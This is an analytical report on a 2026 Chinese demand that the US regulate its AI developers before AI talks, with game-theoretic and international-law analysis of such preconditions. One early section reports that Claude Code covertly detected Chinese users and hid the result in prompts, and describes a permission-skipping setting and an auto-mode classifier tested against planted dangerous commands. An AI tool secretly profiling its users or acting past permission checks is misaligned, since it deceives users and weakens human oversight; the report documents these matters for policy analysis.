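# Making domestic regulation of AI developers a precondition for AI talks between rival states

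## China's demand of August 2026 and its background

On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published terms for talks between China and the United States on artificial intelligence (AI). The terms come at the end of a long essay, *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), or "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. The essay notes that people on the American side were already discussing how to get China to agree to limits on AI models with dangerous capabilities. It says the United States must first prove that safety rules bind its own model companies, and that only then might the two countries reach substantive discussion.

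Such a demand is a precondition, which one side must meet before the other will open talks, or at least substantive ones. It comes in three versions. A state can demand that a rival regulate that rival's AI companies before the two negotiate, as the Chinese writer did. It can require itself to regulate its own companies before negotiating. Or it can refuse to regulate its own companies until comparable rules bind its rival's.

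The companies in question are frontier AI developers, or labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models. American examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose Chinese competitors include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Lab oversight means testing, disclosure, inspection or auditing that a government requires of such companies or carries out itself. A third-party audit is an examination by a body that neither the developer nor its competitors control. Developers also hire outside testers voluntarily, but this report doesn't count that as oversight because no government requires the tests and the developer decides what they examine.

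An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad, or on giving foreigners access to them. The United States lets approved Chinese buyers purchase Nvidia's H200 AI chips, at a 25% surcharge, and blocks the newer Blackwell chips entirely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. In June 2026 it also barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from two of Anthropic's models, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions*.

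### The wording of the two conditions

The first of the writer's two principles is that negotiators must separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The writer complains that Washington treats Chinese models as a threat because they are cheaper and more open. Both sides should look for a scientific definition that each can accept. They could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might do serious damage, and should leave ordinary research and commercial use free of secret interference. The writer concludes that all participating parties "must" (必须) draw this line together.

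The essay then demands that the United States, if it wants to talk about rules, first prove that the rules work equally on its own people. It gives the practical detail in a question that plainly expects a yes. Before Washington asks China to restrict model releases and disclose risks, should it not (是不是应该) first investigate its own companies, publish the purpose, scope and rules of their identification mechanisms (code that works out who or where a user is), and accept a third-party audit? The essay's last sentence returns to assertion, but it demands only proof that safety rules are equally effective for American model companies and does not mention the investigation, the publication or the audit.

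English-language coverage made the demand stricter. Bloomberg, in *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), reported that the United States must prove its companies are subject to "the same safety, disclosure and audit rules", which turns the question into part of the demand. A binding American statute might be enough proof under the Chinese wording, even without an auditor, but it would not be enough under Bloomberg's paraphrase.

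The writer does not specify a standard of proof, a judge or a date. The United States is the party that would "accept" the audit, but it is unclear from the sentence whether auditors would examine the companies, the identification code or the government's own investigation.

It is also hard to see how two governments could jointly draw a safety line before substantive talks, since drawing it is itself substantive work. Yet the writer insists that later negotiations would be pointless unless the parties reasonably resolve who defines the safety boundary. Only the proof about American companies can be a precondition in the strict sense. The demand for a joint line makes more sense as a claim that the talks should settle where the line falls and that Washington should not settle it alone.

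### The allegations against Anthropic

The question about identification mechanisms arose from a discovery about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user found that since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, the software had been checking whether users behind a proxy were in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. It compared the computer's time zone with those of Shanghai and Urumqi and searched the proxy address for Chinese domains. It then encoded the result in the instructions that accompany a user's request by altering the date format and swapping one apostrophe for a near-identical character, changes that users could not see. The release notes did not mention the check, and the Reddit user said Anthropic had scrambled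 the code so that a simple text search would miss it.

On 8 July, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a serious "backdoor" risk in versions 2.1.91 through 2.1.196 of Claude Code, Li and Chen reported for Reuters. The database's operators said the tool could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, had already described the mechanism as an experiment from March, meant to stop unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation, which is training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic gave the same explanation after the warning and added that it does not permit access to Claude in China, according to Quartz (2026).

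Anthropic disputes the word "backdoor", and eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) partly supports it, since no public independent audit had shown that the code allowed remote control or the theft of source code. But Anthropic concedes the core of the complaint, that it classified users without telling them. It had removed the code well before 30 August, so an order to publish how its identification mechanisms work would apply mostly to whatever replaced the experiment. In the remarks that The Decoder quoted, Shihipar spoke only of "stronger mitigations".

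The essay's other complaints about monitoring are weaker. In one, a developer outside China noticed in January that Claude Code was contacting an unnamed website every few seconds. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Data usage*, the tool logs latency, reliability and usage patterns, but not code or file paths, and users can switch the logging off. This logging could explain the regular traffic, though nothing links it to the developer's case. A second complaint, that Claude Code sends the domain names of websites to Anthropic before the user formally gives permission, is at least partly right. Anthropic confirms that before the tool fetches a page, it sends the hostname, but not the full address or the page's contents, to be checked against a list of unsafe sites. Turning off other nonessential traffic does not stop this check, which has its own switch. Anthropic does not specify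 whether the check happens before or after the user gives permission.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts about automatic decisions. The Chinese essay describes users giving up control in steps. A setting named "dangerously-skip-permissions" lets the tool act without asking. An "auto mode" introduced in March 2026 lets a classifier, a second model that reviews each action, decide what to block, and on 14 August this mode became the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents the mode as a safer alternative to the earlier setting. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the new default applied at first only to certain subscription plans, and users could choose another mode. Anthropic justified the change by saying that people approve 97% of permission requests, many of them apparently by reflex. In a study, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted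 dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. These are the company's own figures, from an artificial setting, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. The Chinese essay doesn't mention the study's results or that users can choose another mode.

It cites a line of documentation, according to which the tool enforces permission rules and a prompt cannot change them, as one sign that users are losing control. In context, the line describes a limit on the model, and Anthropic immediately explains how users can change the rules.

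The remaining charges are about power. The writer says Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and put 40 million dollars into an organisation concerned with regulating AI risk, and so helps write the rules meant to bind it. The writer also accuses the company of treating users differently by region and presenting commercial competition as security. Anthropic states openly in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that, for national security reasons, it offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that he is protecting his business. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the American ones and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. He also wants a ban on selling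 powerful chips to Chinese AI companies. Such a ban would both address his fear and help his business, so examining his motives will not show which side of the essay's line it falls on.

### The standing of the account

Bloomberg describes the account as one frequently used to signal official policy thinking, so officials in Washington had good reason to read the essay closely. But the essay has much less authority than a diplomatic note, which is a formal written message from one government to another and states the sender's official position. No official signed the essay, it is addressed to nobody, and Chinese negotiators could adopt its terms, soften them or never raise them. China's Foreign Ministry can also speak in its own name, as it did two weeks later when it responded to Amodei, reported in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

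The essay also did not match what officials were saying privately. Early in August, people familiar with their thinking said that Beijing wanted a relatively warm atmosphere before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 24 September, and a "win-win" approach to AI talks, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. A government can want a cordial summit and also let a media outlet float a hard opening position, since it loses little if the position fails. The public evidence does not show whether that happened here or whether the essay was the work of editors who had a good sense of what officials would welcome.

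The argument was older than the essay. Throughout the spring, Chinese outlets had covered Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes one outlet as saying the quarrel showed the "chaos at the heart of US tech governance". In May 2026, a participant in unofficial US-China exchanges described a position closer to the precondition in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Some Chinese participants held that if the United States was truly worried about frontier AI, it should first strengthen governance at home instead of racing ahead. Many thought that China already had a fairly complete system of AI rules and that Washington lacked even a basic federal one. The Americans usually answered that state laws and existing consumer-protection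 rules already applied.

### US-China talks on AI before the post

The two governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The American side focused on misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side on American restrictions against its AI industry. According to Geopolitechs, many on the American side came away dissatisfied. Some complained privately that Beijing had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the two sides never seriously discussed the risks of frontier models. A few months later, the United States convened a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

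The one concrete result of that period was an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow. It covered only state conduct and placed no obligations on companies.

After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the official dialogue largely stalled and bargaining over AI centred on chips and computing power. That October, at a meeting in the South Korean city of Busan, Trump and Xi did promise to "work together" on the technology. Safety probably returned to the discussion because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 and withheld from general release because it could find software vulnerabilities. On 24 April, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda of the leaders' summit in Beijing the following month. On the eve of the summit, the Carnegie Endowment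 (2026) supported including AI, arguing that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable capabilities and that misuse of a model could do catastrophic harm wherever its developer was based. The Wall Street Journal reported plans for recurring talks about models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools.

The two countries also distrusted each other over technology. Analysts at Fudan University noted that before the summit, the White House science office had issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, principally in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. In July, after Moonshot AI released a model said to rival some of the best American ones, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on developers found to have stolen intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry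 promised "all necessary measures" in response. The Business Times reported that Chinese officials feared others could use Mythos against their country, and asked why Anthropic denied China access to it for normal purposes. Trump told reporters on 29 July that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China".

Officials on both sides nonetheless expected a round of AI talks before Xi's September visit, though they had announced no date when the essay appeared. Bloomberg reported that in July the Chinese side was still asking what the agenda was, partly to decide whom to send.

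## What a precondition is and when a rival would accept one

A government that wants audits of a rival's AI developers can ask for them in several ways, which differ mainly in who takes the first risk. Suppose the United States wants independent audits of China's frontier developers. The Chinese essay of August 2026 made its demand of the United States, but an example with the United States asking is easier to vary because it has chips to trade.

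Washington would be setting a precondition if it refused to open talks until Beijing had ordered the audits. Beijing would then bear the expense and expose some of its companies' secrets before knowing whether it would gain anything from the talks.

Washington could instead open talks with audits as an agenda item, which the two sides discuss without either having promised a result. Beijing could discuss audits, reject them and lose little.

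Washington could instead promise to license more advanced chips if Beijing ordered the audits. This is issue linkage, which makes progress on one subject depend on progress on another.

The two governments could also make a reciprocal commitment, in which each promises to order audits of its own developers if the other does the same, and both sign their orders on the same day. Neither would then have to move first, which matters because *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* observes that whoever moves first in an exchange risks exploitation and has to trust the other side. Signing on the same day only partly solves this problem, because the audits would take months and either government could delay its own.

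These categories overlap. If Beijing refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its chip controls, it would be using linkage as a precondition. A precondition can also require one side to concede the issue that the talks are supposed to settle. According to The National Interest's *The Preconditions Game and Talks with Iran*, Western governments set such a precondition when they required Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment before negotiating.

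Governments have ordinary reasons for wanting something before talks begin. Byman (2016), writing about talks with insurgents, notes that leaders on both sides may want a gesture of good faith. They also fear an embarrassing refusal or looking soft at home, so they often convey their conditions through interviews and media reports. An essay like the one of August 2026 would be another way to convey them.

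*Without Conditions* (Malhotra, 2009) proposed two tests for a sensible precondition. The other side must be able to meet it, and must not lose much of its bargaining power by doing so. A ceasefire by a group that controls its own fighters usually passes both tests, because the group can resume fighting if the talks fail. An audit law is harder to judge because, even if the legislature repeals it, a developer cannot take back what the auditors have already published.

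### How linkage creates and destroys deals

The chip offer might succeed where the demand alone fails. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known linkage proposals looked like attempts to use power over one subject to gain influence over others. They drew another reason for linkage from the economics of exchange: governments can both gain by trading across subjects. As Vaaßen summarises their argument, linkage can overcome disputes over who gains when the parties cannot compensate each other with side payments.

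Suppose audits of Chinese developers would benefit Washington by 10 units and harm Beijing by 6, while chip sales would benefit Beijing by 12 and harm Washington by 7. Neither government would make its concession without getting something in return. If they trade, Washington ends up 3 units better off and Beijing 6.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) describes how adding a subject can also shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose both governments want a hotline for AI accidents, worth 3 to each, but Beijing refuses to sign without the chips. Washington would gain 3 from the hotline and lose 7 on the chips, so it would refuse. Sebenius also allowed that one side could use its power to gain from adding a subject. If the hotline were worth 10 to Washington, it would accept for a net gain of 3, and Beijing would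 get both the hotline and the chips.

A precondition splits up such packages. Beijing might accept audits as its half of a bargain over chips, but if Washington insists on the audits first, Beijing loses 6 before anyone has promised it the 12.

Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that both early papers stressed the extra transaction costs of linkage. According to Vaaßen, Tollison and Willett thought linkage would be unattractive where many parties took part or each party had to represent many interests. A bargain over audits and chips would involve chipmakers, AI developers and security agencies on the American side alone. Some demands go further by requiring that any agreement cover several subjects at once, which Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call negotiation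 tie-in.

### What a government can get approved at home

So far this section has treated each country as a single bargainer. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, argued that leaders play a two-level game, in which they bargain with foreign governments and also with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. Whatever they agree abroad must also win approval at home. Putnam calls this approval "ratification" and uses the word broadly. It covers a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, but also the cooperation of a ministry or trade union without which the agreement would fail in practice.

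A government's win-set is the set of international agreements that would pass at home. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. For example, audit strictness might be scored from 0 to 10. If one government could get anything up to 6 approved, and its rival anything from 3 upwards, they could settle between 3 and 6. If the rival's legislature then insists on at least 5, the range shrinks to between 5 and 6. This helps the rival's negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything weaker. If the legislature insists on at least 7, no deal is possible.

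American negotiators often plead that Congress would never agree. Putnam thought diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship could make this excuse less credibly, which would put Beijing at a disadvantage. He also noted that the other side may respond by demanding that a negotiator secure "negotiating room" at home before talks begin. A demand for domestic regulation can work this way. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its promise because it gains by cheating, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the promise approved. He thought the American separation of powers made involuntary defection more likely and negotiating partners warier. A statute passed before the talks would be some evidence that an American president could deliver on an agreement.

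But a statute also fixes a government's negotiating position. Putnam's example with three groups of constituents fits AI regulation well. Suppose 45% of legislators favour licensing of frontier models but would rather have no agreement than audits. Another 45% favour audits but would rather have no agreement than licensing. The remaining 10% prefer audits but would accept either. An international agreement on licensing or on audits would pass with 55% if the only alternative were no agreement. In a domestic vote between the two, audits would win. If the legislature holds that vote first and binds its negotiator to the result, the negotiator can no longer agree to licensing, even if the rival would accept nothing else.

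Requiring regulation before talks can also make it harder to pass, because a deal with the rival may be the best argument for it. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the United States promised to free its oil prices, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Putnam found that in each country an outnumbered faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that the summit helped it win. He uses the term "synergistic linkage" for an international deal that offers voters or legislators something domestic politics cannot. Some members of Congress who oppose audits of American developers might accept them if Chinese developers faced the same audits, but a precondition requires their votes before they can have that assurance.

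The Bonn deal also suggests that going first can be safe. West Germany and Japan carried out their promises more than six months before Jimmy Carter acted on oil prices. The agreement did not protect them if he broke his word, but he kept it. However, both countries were American allies and expected to deal with Washington again on many other matters.

Putnam thought foreign pressure helped more often than it provoked a backlash, partly because governments tend to drop public pressure when they see it backfire. He expected a backlash to be more likely when the public saw the source of the pressure as an adversary. A president who proposed an AI law after a demand from Beijing would have to explain why the law was not a concession.

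### What a costly act reveals

A rival can also infer something about a government's intentions from how it regulates. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their claims believable. They can sink costs by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands, typically by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In his models, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the models does not seem to work in every real case.

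In a dispute over a precondition, the side that regulates incurs sunk costs, because its developers pay for audits whether or not an agreement follows. The side demanding regulation can make it harder for itself to back down by publicly declaring that it will not talk until the other side regulates.

Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning a war. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible in a model with both effects. AI regulation similarly has a second effect, which is to make models safer at home. A government may order audits for that reason or to get talks, and its rival cannot tell which from the law alone.

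### A model of the target's choice

A simple inequality combines these considerations. The target, meaning the government that faces the demand, gains *A* from an agreement. The chance of an agreement is *p* if the target complies and *q* if it refuses. Regulating gives the target a domestic benefit *b*, such as fewer accidents, and imposes a cost *c*, mainly on its developers. It also does the target political harm *h* by making it seem to obey a rival.

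If the target complies, it can expect *pA* + *b* − *c* − *h*. If it refuses, it can expect *qA*. So it complies if

(*p* − *q*)*A* + *b* ≥ *c* + *h*.

The left side is what the target gains by regulating, and the right side is what it gives up. However large *A* is, the agreement gives the target no reason to regulate if the target is just as likely to get it without complying, because *p* − *q* is then zero.

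Suppose, purely for illustration, that *A* = 100, *p* = 0.4, *b* = 5, *c* = 12 and *h* = 8. The right side is 20. If the target believes it has a 30% chance of an agreement even after refusing (*q* = 0.3), the left side is 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 15, and it refuses. If it puts that chance at only 10%, the left side is 0.3 × 100 + 5 = 35, and it complies. Its decision changes at *q* = 0.25.

These cases differ only in what the target believes would follow a refusal, and that depends largely on whether the demander would really stay away. Suppose that talks have a 40% chance of success whether or not the target has regulated. Then *q* = 0.3 means the target sees a 75% chance that the demander will give in and talk anyway, and *q* = 0.1 means it sees a 25% chance. The target complies only if it puts that chance at 62.5% or less.

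In the same example, the government's choice also depends on who proposes the regulation. Malhotra points out that governments set preconditions for themselves too, for instance by waiting for enough support among their constituents. A government that chooses on its own to regulate before negotiating does not look obedient, so *h* falls to about zero. With *q* = 0.3, the comparison becomes 15 against 12, and the government regulates, although it refused under the same circumstances when a rival made the demand.

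A demand can even prevent regulation that would otherwise have happened. If *b* rises to 15, audits are worth more to the target than the 12 they cost, so it would order them without a foreign demand. A public demand from a rival adds the political cost of 8 and brings the right side back to 20. If the target thinks refusal would reduce the chance of an agreement only from 40% to 36%, the left side is 4 + 15 = 19, and the target refuses.

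The political damage also depends on how the demander asks. Putnam reports that during the preparations for Bonn, American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. Officials who wanted a tougher energy policy could use the pressure at home, so for them *h* was negative. A private request from Beijing might likewise do an American president less political damage than a public one, although a leak would remove the difference.

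### Whether the demander would stay away

The demander presumably most wants to talk after the target has regulated. But if the target refuses, the demander must choose between talks without regulation and no talks. Its threat to stay away is credible only if it prefers no talks.

Suppose an agreement is worth 50 to the demander and unconditional talks have a 40% chance of producing one. The talks are then worth 20, or 15 after subtracting 5 for the political harm of holding them. Staying away is worth zero, so the demander would eventually give in. A target that understands this sets *q* equal to *p*, which leaves only its domestic benefit of 5 on the left side, so it refuses.

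The demander's choice could change if it publicly vows not to talk unless the target complies. If breaking the vow would lower its payoff by 20, unconditional talks are worth −5 to it and it stays away. The target should then expect no agreement if it refuses, so its left side rises to 45 and it complies. But if the target cannot comply, perhaps because its legislature blocks the law, the vow prevents talks, and the demander loses an expected 15 and the target an expected 40.

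A government that fears a catastrophe from AI has a strong reason to want an agreement, which makes its threat to refuse talks less believable. A government that gains from delay, or has little interest in an agreement, can make the threat easily. Malhotra argues that preconditions appeal to politicians who oppose negotiations, because an unmet one gives them an excuse to avoid talks. Preconditions also appeal to supporters of negotiations who fear public opposition, because one that the other side meets is an early success to show at home. A government's insistence on a precondition is therefore poor evidence that it wants the talks to succeed.

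### Telling a serious negotiator from an insincere one

The demander may hope that regulation will reveal whether the target is serious. Suppose the first set of numbers still applies, but the target could be one of two types. A serious target values an agreement at 100. An insincere one mostly wants to be seen negotiating and values an agreement at only 30.

With *q* = 0.1, regulating is worth 35 to the serious target, which is more than the burden of 20, so it regulates. Regulating is worth only 0.3 × 30 + 5 = 14 to the insincere target, so it refuses. Regulation separates the two because its burden lies between these values. A target will regulate if and only if it values an agreement at 50 or more.

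With *q* = 0.3, that threshold rises to 150 and both targets refuse. A demander with a weak threat therefore cannot treat a refusal as evidence of bad faith, since a serious negotiator would have refused too. The same is true if the political cost is very high. When *h* is 25 instead of 8, even the serious target facing a firm threat compares 35 with 37 and refuses.

Passing regulation can also be uninformative. If the domestic benefit were 25, both targets would regulate even with no prospect of talks, so the law would show only that they wanted it for domestic reasons.

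Empty laws are a more practical problem. Suppose the target can pass a law that looks like real regulation but brings no benefit and no burden, and the demander cannot tell the difference. The insincere target then passes the empty law, because 9 exceeds the political damage of 8. The serious target would prefer the empty law too, because it gives the same chance of an agreement with less burden. Passing a law distinguishes the serious target from the insincere one only if the demander can check that auditors have real access and that developers must act on the auditors' findings.

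### What the model leaves out

In the model, complying leaves the value of an agreement unchanged. Malhotra's concern about leverage suggests this is often wrong, because a target that has already granted audits can no longer trade them for concessions. Suppose regulating first reduces the target's gain from the eventual agreement from 100 to 60. With *q* = 0.1, the left side of its comparison is now 0.4 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 + 5 = 19, which is less than 20, so it refuses a demand it would otherwise have accepted. Reciprocal commitment avoids much of this loss, since each side gives up leverage only when the other does.

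The model also represents the target as one person who can choose to comply. An American president can propose a statute but needs Congress to pass it. An administration that tries and fails may suffer politically for having listened to Beijing and still have no law. Chinese negotiators who count only a statute as compliance are therefore asking for something their American counterparts do not control.

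Leaders may also have aims that neither their country's interests nor its domestic politics explain. Putnam's example is Woodrow Wilson, who refused reservations to the Versailles Treaty even though Britain and France were ready to accept them and they would probably have won the treaty the Senate's approval. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on those talks to challenge Putnam's theory.

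Delay also matters. Malhotra warned that delaying talks with North Korea would strengthen its position as its nuclear capability grew. AI developers likewise keep training models while diplomats argue about who should regulate first, so an agreement may be worth less, or be harder to reach, by the time the target state complies. A side that expects to catch up during the delay has a reason to set a demanding condition and wait.

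Both governments would also have to guess most of the quantities in the inequality. Putnam found that even the negotiators at Bonn, who were allies and had every opportunity to talk, were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. Most American officials did not realise that Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, privately favoured the economic stimulus he was publicly resisting. Washington and Beijing have much less contact on AI, and either could easily misjudge how much the other would give up for an agreement or how humiliating it would find the condition.

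## Whether the law allows such a condition

Under international law, a government is largely free to refuse talks until a rival regulates its AI companies. Refusing is unlawful if the government has already bound itself to negotiate, and any sanctions it uses to back up the demand may break a trade treaty. American constitutional law is less settled. Lawyers for the president and for Congress have disagreed about whether Congress can keep a president out of talks with China, and a president acting alone could meet only part of a Chinese demand for regulation.

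### When a state has a duty to negotiate

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) that states may start or end negotiations as they like unless they have agreed to bind themselves. Bolivia, which lost its coastline to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, had asked the court to declare that Chile had to negotiate over giving it sovereign access to the sea. The judges refused by twelve votes to three. The UN Charter requires members to settle disputes peacefully, but it lets them choose the method, and negotiation is only one of several it lists.

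Bolivia relied on decades of friendly Chilean statements. At a meeting in 1920, for example, Chile said it was willing to seek a route to the sea for its neighbour. The Court called such remarks politically significant but found no intention to create a legal duty. According to the minutes of the 1920 meeting, Bolivia's own foreign minister said the declarations created no rights or obligations. The Court also rejected Bolivia's argument that all the statements together had a legal effect that none had alone.

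By that test, the agreement between Trump and Xi in Busan to "work together" on AI does not oblige either government to hold talks. The two countries' 1979 agreement on science and technology, which they have repeatedly extended, requires each side to encourage contacts between agencies, universities and other bodies "as appropriate", according to the Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011). That wording lets each government judge which contacts are appropriate, so the agreement would be a weak basis for demanding talks on AI safety.

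Some treaties do create a duty to negotiate. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds both the United States and China, commits its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read this as an obligation to achieve a precise result, not just to hold talks. If either government refused disarmament talks until the other had regulated its AI developers, the other could plausibly accuse it of breaching Article VI. It could not make the same complaint about a refusal to discuss AI.

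A duty to negotiate can also arise from special circumstances. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed between them. The Court told them to settle the boundaries by agreement, through "meaningful" negotiations in which no party insists on its own position without considering any change to it. Two countries whose AI models could harm each other are in a slightly similar position, since neither can remove the danger alone. But the Court relied on a body of law about overlapping seabed claims, and AI has no equivalent.

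The legality of a precondition depends partly on when a government sets it. Before a government has bound itself to negotiate, it can demand a law requiring audits of AI developers, or any other condition. If it signs a binding agreement to hold AI talks and then refuses to start until the other side passes such a law, it risks breaching its duty of good faith. It could avoid this risk by writing the condition into the agreement. Even a binding duty to negotiate does not normally oblige the parties to reach a deal.

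In 2011 Chile's president attached three conditions to a proposal on Bolivia's access to the sea, one of which was that Bolivia amend its constitution. The two sides could not agree and the talks ended. The International Court of Justice recounted this without criticism, but Bolivia had not asked it to rule on the conditions. The episode therefore shows only that states make such demands in ordinary diplomacy.

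A government that met a precondition and was then refused talks might still have a claim. Under the doctrine of estoppel, a state can lose the right to go back on a clear statement if another state has relied on it and suffered as a result. Bolivia's estoppel claim failed because Chile had expressed willingness without accepting an obligation, and because Bolivia had not shown that relying on Chile's statements had harmed it. A government that had imposed expensive audits on its own developers could show harm more easily. It would still need a clear promise of talks from someone with authority to speak for the other state, which the unsigned Chinese essay of August 2026 does not provide.

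Neither China nor the United States accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the Court could hear a dispute between them only if both consented or a treaty provided for it. Its decisions matter here mostly because diplomats and government lawyers can cite them in arguments.

### Regulation as a domestic matter

A state with no duty to negotiate must still respect the rule of non-intervention, which forbids coercing another state on matters that state may decide freely. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. It had also cut off aid and trade.

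The International Court of Justice gave the choice of a political, economic, social and cultural system as an example of a matter that each state decides freely. Regulating AI companies is another such matter, at least unless a treaty covers it. The court applied the same principle even to weapons, and said that the only legal limits on a state's armaments are those the state has accepted. If a government may build as many tanks as it likes, it can presumably also let companies train AI models without oversight. The reverse condition, refusing to regulate at home until the rival does, is lawful for the same reason.

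The Court protected this freedom only so long as a state's domestic policy violates no international obligation. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, it had held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. If a government knew that a developer's AI agents were breaking into foreign computer systems and did nothing, the victim state could argue that it was demanding only what international law already required. The argument would be much weaker against a government that had failed to guard against future accidents.

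A domestic matter can also be the subject of a treaty. When the United States accused Nicaragua of breaking a promise to hold free elections, the International Court of Justice considered whether a state could bind itself on such a matter. It saw no obstacle, since a sovereign state can accept limits on its sovereignty. But it found that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. The court added that even if the pledge had been legally binding, Nicaragua had made it to the Organization of American States, so the United States had no right to insist that Nicaragua fulfil it. By the same reasoning, China could not claim a legal right to enforce a promise about AI audits that an American president had made only to American voters.

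### Whether refusing talks is coercion

The International Court of Justice described coercion as the "very essence" of prohibited intervention and found it plainly present in American support for the contras. The United States had also ended its aid to Nicaragua, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and finally imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these economic measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they amounted to systematic intervention. But the Court could not regard them as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

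If a much larger trading partner's embargo on Nicaragua was not unlawful intervention, it is hard to see how refusing to hold talks could be. The embargo cost Nicaragua income it had been earning, while a government that rejects a demand to regulate its AI developers keeps its trade and its existing rules and loses only talks it had no right to.

The best counterargument comes from the Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1970 and which the Court treated as evidence of customary law. It condemns the use of economic, political or any other measures to coerce a state into subordinating its sovereign rights. The United States had dismissed a similar 1965 declaration as a mere statement of political intention, but it did not say this when the Assembly adopted the later one. The word "political" could cover a refusal to talk, and the demand aims to change a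 decision that belongs to the other state, though most diplomacy does the same. But the declaration applies only to coercion, and a government that badly wants a meeting is not coerced merely because its rival attaches a condition to it.

Adding a threat of sanctions would bring the condition closer to unlawful intervention. Suppose Washington said it would cut off all sales of AI chips to China unless Beijing ordered audits of Chinese developers. If Beijing refused, it would lose something it already had. Under the 1986 judgment, the threat would probably still not violate the rule against intervention, because the Court said that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. If Washington threatened force or a destructive cyberattack, it would plainly be coercing Beijing.

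However, the 1986 ruling on economic pressure only weakly supports a general right to use it. The judges addressed the point in a single sentence, gave no reasons and limited their finding to the measures before them. A court might rule differently on harsher sanctions meant to force a state to pass a particular law. Some governments have also taken a stricter view since then. The European Union's 2023 anti-coercion regulation counts a threat to restrict trade as economic coercion if its purpose is to make the Union or a member state adopt a particular measure. The regulation governs only the Union's own response and does not bind China or the United States, but it shows that the lawfulness of such threats is open to dispute.

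Treaties are the more practical limit on sanctions. The United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956, and the International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo violated it. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the Court found that the embargo did not qualify. The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules have their own security exception, so a sanction by either country tied to AI regulation would raise similar questions. Each government would probably claim the exception, and that claim would be easier to defend for a ban on advanced chips than for a tariff on furniture.

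### Whether Congress could impose the condition

Congress might want to require domestic AI rules before any American official negotiates with China about AI. It passed a law with a similar structure in April 2011. The Wolf Amendment barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to cooperate bilaterally "in any way" with China or any Chinese-owned company unless a later law specifically authorised it. An AI version might forbid spending on AI talks with China until a federal statute required audits of frontier developers.

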